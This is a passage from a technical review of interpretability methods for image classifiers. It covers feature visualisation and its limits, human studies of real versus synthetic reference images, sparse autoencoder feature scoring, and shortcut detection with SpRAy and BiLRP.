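This change of description affects the path the search takes, but not which picture gives the strongest response. The path matters because the program stops before reaching that picture. Olah and colleagues found that the response kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and they couldn't tell whether the new description only speeds up the search or leads it to different pictures. They treat colour similarly, using correlations between colours measured in the training photographs, so some of the natural look of the colours comes from those photographs.

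Their standard settings combine the shifts with the wave description. The program takes 2,560 steps, and at each one it shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

The most realistic pictures come from adjusting the input of a generator trained on photographs, such as the decoder of a VAE, instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of such a picture come from the network being studied and which from the generator.

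### What advocates hope to learn

Google Research's announcement of the article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how units change across the layers of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), an ImageNet classifier. Early units detect edges, and later ones combine these into textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. If the pictures are accurate, they show how the network builds up a classification.

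Olah and colleagues also argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what accompanies it. The training photographs that most strongly activate the "horse" output might all contain both a horse and a source tag. If the output depends only on the tag, optimisation can raise that output without adding a horse to the picture.

A single optimised picture can still mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, it looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several pictures at once, with a penalty for similarity. They measured similarity by multiplying the responses of every pair of feature maps in a layer, summing the products over all positions, and comparing the resulting tables by their cosine. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly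 consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

The similarity penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

### Testing how the layers process the pictures

A synthetic image of cat fur might activate a network's "cat" output through a path in the network that photographs of cats never activate. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in an unmodified Inception-V1. The paper also shows that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

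They chose output units because it is known which class each one stands for. For ten randomly selected classes, they made ten visualisations each with Olah and colleagues' method and collected ImageNet validation photographs that the network classified correctly. At each layer, they measured the Spearman rank correlation between the activations for pairs of pictures. Photographs of the same class set the upper standard, and photographs of different classes the lower one. They then placed the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class on that scale:

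$$\frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation}} - \rho_{\text{different class}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different class}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualisation as similarly to a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph, and a score of 0 means no more similarly than it does a photograph of an aeroplane. For example, if the correlation with a cat photograph were 0.21 for the visualisation, 0.20 for an aeroplane photograph and 0.30 for another cat photograph, the score would be 0.1.

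The score was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, where units respond to edges and colours, but the differences extend into layers that supposedly detect object parts. Some agreement in the final layers is unsurprising, because the program optimised the pictures for a unit in the last layer.

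Geirhos and colleagues checked whether visualisations fail simply because they look nothing like photographs, in which case any unfamiliar picture would fail too. They used ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, whose objects belong to none of those classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection were still much more similar to one another than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. A modest change in the kind of photograph is therefore an unlikely cause, but the check doesn't rule out a larger change. Unfamiliar photographs were also compared only with one another, not with familiar ones. Comparing paintings of cats with photographs of cats would match the original test more closely.

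The layout of the pictures may also lower the score. The largest layer contains 802,816 values, one for each filter at each position. A visualisation that repeats a cat's face across the picture could therefore activate the right filters in the wrong places. Averaging each feature map over its positions before comparing would show how much layout affects the score. The published result also covers only one network, ten classes and one visualisation method, although the same test could be applied to others.

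A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to grass, but its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The network's layers might process that picture much like the photographs, so it would pass the test despite wrongly suggesting that the unit responds to cows.

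### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Better constraints might make visualisations pass the test, but they can't remove a more basic limitation, which is that a maximum says little about the rest of a function. Consider two units that respond to the brightness of a single pixel. Both responses are made of two straight pieces that meet at a brightness of 0.5:

| Brightness | First unit | Second unit |
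|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect optimisation, maximising either unit's response gives a white pixel, and minimising it gives a black one. But a medium grey pixel barely activates the first unit and almost fully activates the second. Because the visualisations are identical, anyone using them alone to predict the response to grey must make the same prediction for both units, and it will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

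Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a set of theorems. They suppose that the user has an ideal visualisation, which supplies the strongest and weakest pictures and the exact responses to both. The user may apply any rule to predict the response to a new picture. Guessing halfway between the two extremes can never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \leq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2},$$

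where $f$ is the unit's response and $\hat{f}$ the guess. The main theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every unit, there is another with the same visualisation for which the rule does at least as badly as this.

Additional knowledge about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows | Can they predict the response? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
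|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls | No | No |
| A limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is tight |
| It is convex (never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of several pixels | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

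Both units in the example are piecewise linear and always increasing, and a very small ReLU network can compute either one, so the first three kinds of knowledge are not enough to tell them apart.

A limit on how steeply a response can change can help the user infer its values between known points. If a response rises from 0 at black to 1 at white, and the user knows that its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line. With a limit of 2, it could stay at 0 until medium grey and then rise, or rise to 1 by medium grey and stay there, so the user can't tell what the response to medium grey is.

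Knowing that the response is convex only narrows the possibilities. A convex response that rises from 0 at black to 1 at white could be a straight line, or it could stay at 0 until medium grey and then rise linearly. At medium grey, these responses are 0.5 and 0, so the unavoidable error shrinks from half the range to a quarter. At a brightness of 0.7, they are 0.7 and 0.4, so the user still can't tell whether the response is closer to its value at black or at white.

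The maximising image may not reveal what a unit computes, even if the unit is only a weighted sum of two pixels. The sums $0.99x_1 + 0.01(1 - x_2)$ and $0.01x_1 + 0.99(1 - x_2)$ are both largest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and smallest when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first sum is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. Because brightness is limited, the maximising image shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

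In this case, a constraint can add useful information. If the program maximises a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ minus a penalty $\lambda \|x\|^2$, the best picture is $w / (2\lambda)$, as long as it stays within the allowed brightness, so its pixels are proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation might make such units predictable, but this calculation requires knowing that the unit is a weighted sum.

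More pictures don't solve the problem in general, because two functions can share five or ten local maxima and still differ close to each of them. This also limits what Olah and colleagues' sets of varied pictures can guarantee. The same limit applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, although photographs easily pass the processing test.

Like the impossibility theorems for saliency maps, these results concern the worst case. A person's guesses can still be right for a particular unit, and people do perform above chance in experiments. But the user has no way to know in advance whether the guesses will work for that unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units for which such guesses work.

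### Transformers and more natural pictures

Newer methods extend feature visualisation to vision transformers and try to make the results look less artificial. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies one such method, MACO, to the outputs and intermediate layers of two kinds of transformer. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency in the image to that of a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up. This prevents any frequency from dominating the image, but it also gives every unit's image the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

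Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stop maximising the response altogether. They take a set of reference photographs and adjust the synthetic picture until the values in each feature map have a similar distribution to those for the photographs. To compare two feature maps, the program sorts the values in each and measures the difference between the sorted lists. For an output unit, the references are random photographs of its class. Görgün and colleagues then checked how often the network assigned each picture to the class it was meant to show:

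| Network | Standard method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L-16, a vision transformer | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32, a vision transformer | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

The low figures for the older methods are surprising because both methods try to raise the score of that class. Görgün and colleagues think that irrelevant details in the pictures also raise the scores of other classes. CLIP, which was not used in the optimisation, recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16, compared with 3.9% of MACO's and 64.8% of real photographs.

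These are good results for recognisability, but the main experiments don't include the layer-by-layer processing test. VITAL would have an advantage in that test because it matches activations in some of the layers the test examines. But even a perfect match would not guarantee a pass, because sorting discards position. For example, a feature map with the values 0, 5 and 1 exactly matches one with 5, 1 and 0 after sorting, although their rank correlation is −0.5.

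The reference photographs can also add content that the unit doesn't use. If many horse photographs contain a source tag, matching their activations could put a tag in the synthetic image even when the "horse" output ignores it. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this risk by weighting activations with layer-wise relevance propagation, so the result depends on how faithful those relevance scores are.

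Another objection to maximisation, from Zhou and colleagues, is that the picture that produces the strongest response may be very unusual. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts brain activity. An optimised picture raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns against concluding that the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

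Their alternative, EnergyDPS, draws sample pictures from a distribution that favours strong responses but stays as close as possible to natural photographs:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a picture according to a *diffusion model*, a generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the unit's response. Suppose three kinds of picture make up 90%, 9% and 1% of photographs, and the unit's responses to them are 0, 1 and 3. Maximisation would always choose the third kind. With $\beta = 1$, samples would contain the three kinds in proportions of about 67%, 18% and 15%, so a user would also see pictures that excite the unit moderately.

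Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. They targeted learned features, each summarising a pattern of activity across many units. For 100 randomly chosen features, at similar levels of response, EnergyDPS's pictures scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality and MACO's scored 0.42. The main experiments assess picture quality and whether raters find a shared meaning, but not how the layers process the pictures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural pictures may hide evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural.

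Other recent methods also use generators. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model turns it into a picture that excites the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that this limits the explanation to what a prompt can express. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, combine a VAE with a diffusion model and change the latent code directly, which avoids a separate optimisation for every picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models themselves, starting from a picture in which the feature has already been strengthened.

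There is some evidence that networks respond to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. *CoSy* (2024) compared the responses of output units to photographs and to pictures from a text-to-image model for 50 classes, and found that the responses largely overlapped. But output units are in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues found the large differences in earlier layers.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does report a pass on a version of the processing test. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

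$$s(\tau(x)) - \lambda \left\| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \right\|,$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise and $f_\ell$ gives the activations at an early layer. The penalty keeps those activations close to the photograph's. Averaged over all layers, the resulting pictures correlated with photographs of the target class more strongly than the photographs did with one another, while conventional visualisations again did badly.

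The synthetic images pass partly because of how they are made. The starting photograph would do well before any optimisation, and the penalty favours similarity inside the network. Without the penalty, the pictures drifted towards conventional visualisations. A simple statistical effect may help explain why they beat real photographs. If each photograph's activations are a class average plus unrelated variation of equal size, two photographs correlate at 0.5, but the average correlates with each of them at 0.71. A picture that exaggerates what is typical of a class can therefore score above any ordinary photograph from that class.

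An image that the network processes naturally can still suggest a wrong explanation. *Feature Accentuation* altered a photograph of an iguana to strengthen the network's "school bus" output, and the picture acquired features of a bus, although that output was among those the original photograph inhibited most. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore adds a saliency map that hides changes in areas irrelevant to the output, which again raises the question of whether the map is faithful.

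### Visualisations as hypotheses

Despite their results, Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them. They advise combining it with other methods, including real examples. Olah and colleagues had already written that feature visualisation would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

In their fur example, the first picture suggested dogs' heads, the varied pictures suggested fur, and photographs provided a check that didn't depend on the optimisation. A stronger check would measure the unit's response to many photographs with and without fur, including ones the researchers hadn't selected for a strong response. For the cow on grass, a researcher could remove the cow from a photograph and see whether the unit still responds to the grass.

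## Whether people understand a unit better from real or synthetic images

Olah and colleagues used photographs to check what their synthetic images suggested about a unit. Photographs can also explain a unit on their own, and finding them takes much less work than optimising an image. Several experiments have tested whether photographs or synthetic images help people more, by asking them to predict how a unit will respond to a new image.

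### Sorting a dataset by one unit's response

To find the photographs, a program runs every image in a dataset through the network and sorts the images by the unit's response. If the unit is a whole feature map, the program averages its values over all positions to get one number per image. A person then looks at the first few images and tries to work out what they share. Unlike a nearest-neighbour ranking, which compares whole representations with that of a test image, this ranking uses only one unit and needs no test image.

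The top images show little about a unit's moderate responses. In ImageNet's training set, some 12,800 images excite a unit more than a photograph at the 99th percentile does, and a viewer typically sees nine of them.

The ranking also depends on the dataset. If the dataset contains only bird photographs, the top images will all be birds, even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a fur coat.

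Real images also cannot show which of several features that occur together a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. Synthetic images are supposed to solve this by including only what raises the unit's response.

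### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much real and synthetic images help people understand a feature map in Inception-V1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excite the feature map and nine that drive its response as low as possible. These were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that excites the feature map.

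In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 feature maps. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other feature maps, the gap was wider, at 91% correct with real images and 72% with synthetic ones. With only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were 73% and 64%. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Feature maps that Borowski and colleagues had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones, but there were only nine of them, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

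The task measures whether people can recognise another extreme example. Borowski and colleagues report that, because of a small bug, the strongly activating photographs all came from the top 110 of 50,000. Photographs may also have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs, but the researchers reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images.

But a viewer can answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. If the reference images show birds and the choice is between a bird and a lorry, someone who thinks the unit detects beaks will do as well as someone who knows it detects feathers.

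### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. One copy had the square where it lowered the unit's response most, and the other had it where the response fell least. Participants had to say which copy excites the unit more.

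Each set of reference images went to 50 online participants, and two of the authors also did the task with every set:

| Reference images | Online participants | Two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People can do better than chance without reference images because the covered photographs themselves contain clues. Hiding part of an animal, for example, is likely to matter more than hiding part of the sky. A simple rule that picks the copy whose square hides the less varied area was right 63% of the time. Reference images raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points, which made them only about four points more accurate than this rule, even though the rule uses no information about the unit.

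Synthetic images did not beat photographs in the covering task, where they should have done so if they isolate the cause of a response. But the large lead that photographs had in the earlier experiments also disappeared. Part of that lead may have come from people matching photographs that look alike, which doesn't help when both choices are copies of the same picture. However, the covering task is also much harder, which left less room for any difference to appear.

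Because the square has a fixed size, one that covers a dog's eye may also cover much of its face, so a participant can choose correctly without knowing which of the two excites the unit. Every photograph in the task also excited its unit strongly before the square was added, so the results don't show how well people understand a unit's moderate responses.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

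Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time to test whether progress in computer vision had made units easier to understand. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained only on ImageNet and others on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

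With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80% on all nine networks. None was clearly easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and scores were slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from scale.

Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every network where people saw both. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped noticeably more than those from the ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did not make this comparison for the vision transformers. The only published method for making synthetic images for these networks includes a step that adds large-scale noise, which they considered hard to justify, and without that step the images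 were unintelligible.

The 80% score, which suggests that people understand the units fairly well, depends on using the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but took the photographs to be judged from the 99th percentile of responses and its counterpart at the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. In further tests with only photographs as references, accuracy was lower still at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

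The harder version may have been unfair. A unit might respond most strongly to one thing and slightly less strongly to another, in which case the top images could not prepare anyone for the question. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue against this on the grounds that the responses form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is weak evidence because responses to feathers and to leaves, for example, could overlap enough to form one smooth curve. But if a unit does respond to both, someone who has seen only the feathers still misunderstands what it responds to.

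### An automatic judge of image pairs

Paying people to judge every unit in GoogLeNet, which has roughly seven thousand, would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares pictures using DreamSim, a model whose similarity scores were tuned to match human judgements.

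Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs to choose between, and $s$ a photograph's average similarity to a set. The program estimates the probability of a correct choice as

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The probability is above one half when $q^+$ leans towards the strongly activating images more than $q^-$ does. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

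These scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units. Because people's accuracy on each unit was estimated from only about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the units it rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group easy and the second hard.

The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and gave lower scores to networks that classify more accurately. This is a stronger result than the nine-network study could give, provided that the program would agree with people about networks they have never judged.

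The judge compares only how pictures look and has no information about what makes a unit respond, yet it predicts people's accuracy about as well as the noise allows. A unit's score in the two-photograph task therefore probably reflects mainly how much its top images resemble one another and differ from the bottom ones.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

All these experiments explain single units but, as Olah and colleagues noticed, a unit can respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a unit that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. One common explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over several units and each unit helps represent several concepts.

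A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that takes an encoder's representation $v$, rather than an image, and rewrites it as a longer list $z$ in which most numbers are zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

In the simplest version, training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to minimise

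$$\|v - \hat{v}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

The squared distance keeps the rebuilt representation $\hat{v}$ close to the original, and the sum pushes the numbers in $z$ towards zero. Other versions keep only the $K$ largest numbers and set the rest to zero. Each position in $z$ is a *feature*, and the set of features is the *dictionary*.

Training uses no labels, so the features have no names. Researchers usually name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, the top images for feature 3067 show white throats and black eyes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the approach from encoders such as DINOv2 to image generators and to language models that accept images.

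Names chosen this way have the same weaknesses as any explanation based on top images. Feature 3067 might respond to the throat, the eyes, both together or something else these birds share.

### Scoring whether the top images belong together

One requirement for a good name is that the top images have something in common. Pach and colleagues measure this with a *MonoSemanticity score*, which compares every pair among $N$ images:

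$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}^k_n\, \tilde{a}^k_m\, s_{nm}.$$

Here $\tilde{a}^k_n$ is feature $k$'s response to image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between a separate encoder's embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. Pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature get the most weight.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing 71 people pairs of image sets and asking which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

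In the CLIP layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best sparse autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary was no larger than the representation. With one type of autoencoder and a dictionary 64 times as large, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer. These figures are only the highest scores, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a high-scoring feature. A feature that responds only to two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1 without representing any general concept.

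The printed formula doesn't fit these results. Suppose three images have rescaled responses of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. The weighted similarities add up to 0.756. Dividing by the total weight, 0.98, gives 0.77, but dividing by the number of pairs, as in the formula, gives 0.25. If we add seven images that don't activate the feature, dividing by the total weight still gives 0.77, but the formula gives 0.017. A feature that is inactive for most images could never score 0.9 by the printed formula, so the reported scores were presumably calculated by dividing by the total weight.

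This may matter for later studies such as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), which tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder, with about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their features active at a time. The autoencoders' MonoSemanticity scores were far lower, between 0.0004 and 0.106. For every combination of encoder and dataset, the kinds with a larger share of active features scored higher. The printed formula would produce this order even if all three kinds had equally coherent images. The autoencoders were also trained on image patches rather than whole images, which could also have lowered the scores.

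Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran the random-weights control for this score. The score, averaged over all features, barely differed between trained sparse autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. A high average is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has learned anything. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, so the result doesn't contradict Pach and colleagues' user study.

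*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clear the common theme of a feature's images is and whether the images contain several themes, and compares these measures with people's judgements. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses no separate encoder. For two images that activate a feature, it divides the number of features that both images activate by the number that at least one activates. If one image activates features 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates 2, 3 and 4, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Images with similar surroundings score higher, so a feature that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and deckchairs could score badly even though "stripes" describes it accurately.

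### Testing a name on new images

A feature's name can be wrong even when its top images form a coherent set. Chiaburu and colleagues test the name with a method first developed for language models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and use a captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. They give a language model the captions for five of a feature's ten top images, along with the feature's response to each patch, and it generates a name. They then give it the captions for the other five top images and five random ones, and it uses the name to predict the feature's response to every patch. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

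Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setting, shuffling the captions among the patches lowered the average from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions described.

A low score is harder to interpret because the captions may have omitted the detail the feature responds to. Many of the proposed names were generic. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* makes a similar objection for language models, that such a score does not separate the quality of the one-sentence explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

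These scores did not correlate with the MonoSemanticity scores. This fits the idea that coherence and a predictive name are different things, but the detail lost in the captions and the doubt about the MonoSemanticity formula could each have hidden a relationship.

To find out whether the language model judges features as people do, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people the same two tasks, naming and predicting. The model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also predicted responses better than the average person, with 0.66 against 0.51 for a feature it labelled "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water". But the survey covered only those two features, so there is much less evidence for this judge than for the image-comparing program, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel checked on hundreds of units.

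The test also uses only top images and random ones, so it has the same limitation as Borowski and colleagues' task. If a feature responds to feathers, someone who named it "bird" would still predict a strong response in most of the right patches.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues come closest to separating plumage from the kind of bird that has it. They start from photographs in which people have marked attributes, such as a striped belly, and look for features that are active on the same photographs. An attribute may be split among several features, such as one for each kind of bird that has it. They therefore allow up to three features to match an attribute, and count the attribute as present if any of them is active.

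They then use an image generator to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, for example by giving a plain-bellied bird a striped belly. Their score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that the edit removed. Suppose that, in 100 edited pairs, the "striped" features switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "plain" features switch off 40 times and on 10 times. The score is then 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85, out of a possible 2.

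Unlike the MonoSemanticity score, this score fell almost to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations. It also did not always improve when the matching it depends on improved. On bird photographs, with an autoencoder that keeps only the largest responses, larger dictionaries matched the attributes better, up to 2,048 features. This held even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary. But the response to edits was best in small dictionaries and became sharply worse in larger ones.

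Features that occur together could explain this. A large dictionary might contain a feature for one species whose members all have striped bellies. That feature would match "striped belly" well, but painting stripes on a bird of another species would not activate it.

The test depends on the quality of the edits, since a generator might change more than the belly. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand, and found that features matched to unedited attributes stayed stable. A more lasting limitation is that the test only works for attributes someone has already annotated. The edited bird pictures cover 45 attributes, so a feature that responds to anything else remains untested, even if its top images look convincing.

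## Finding shortcuts that nobody was looking for

Nobody had thought to annotate the source tag on the horse photographs. The tag was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

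Explanations have sometimes revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected. But when researchers planted shortcuts, people who hadn't been warned did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

### Clustering saliency maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag in individual saliency maps. The test scores did not reveal it. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above all others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the neural network, which did not depend on the tag. Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so they developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, to sort the maps for a whole class into groups.

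SpRAy computes a map for every picture with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups them by similarity. Suppose there is a link of strength 1 between maps A and B, another between C and D, and a weak link of 0.1 between B and C. A simple version of the method puts these links into a matrix called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one map's links, and each other entry is minus the strength of the link between two maps:

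$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1.1 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The number of eigenvalues close to zero equals the number of well-separated groups, so the jump from 0.1 to 2 indicates two groups. If the link between B and C also had strength 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and no single jump would stand out.

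SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's maps for horse pictures into four groups. In one group the maps marked the horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other signs of a riding event. In the other two they marked the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differed, which suggests that a cue appearing in random places would be harder to find this way.

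SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so they had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. On aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue areas, which the network had learned to use as evidence for an aeroplane. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large jumps, which led the researchers to the group of maps that marked the padding. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

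### Splitting a similarity into pairs of pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to maps of a class score, which an encoder trained without labels doesn't have. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead asked why an encoder treats two pictures as similar. They used BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues presented in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). BiLRP compares two pictures and shows which part of one matches which part of the other, whereas the label-free saliency map explains a picture's similarity to itself.

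For a linear encoder with matrix $W$, the similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ splits exactly into one term for each pair of pixels:

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'},$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the column of $W$ for pixel $i$. Take the earlier encoder with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The images (2, 1) and (1, 0) have the representations (3, 1) and (1, 0), so their similarity is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. It splits as follows:

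| | First pixel of (1, 0) | Second pixel of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel of (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Second pixel of (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

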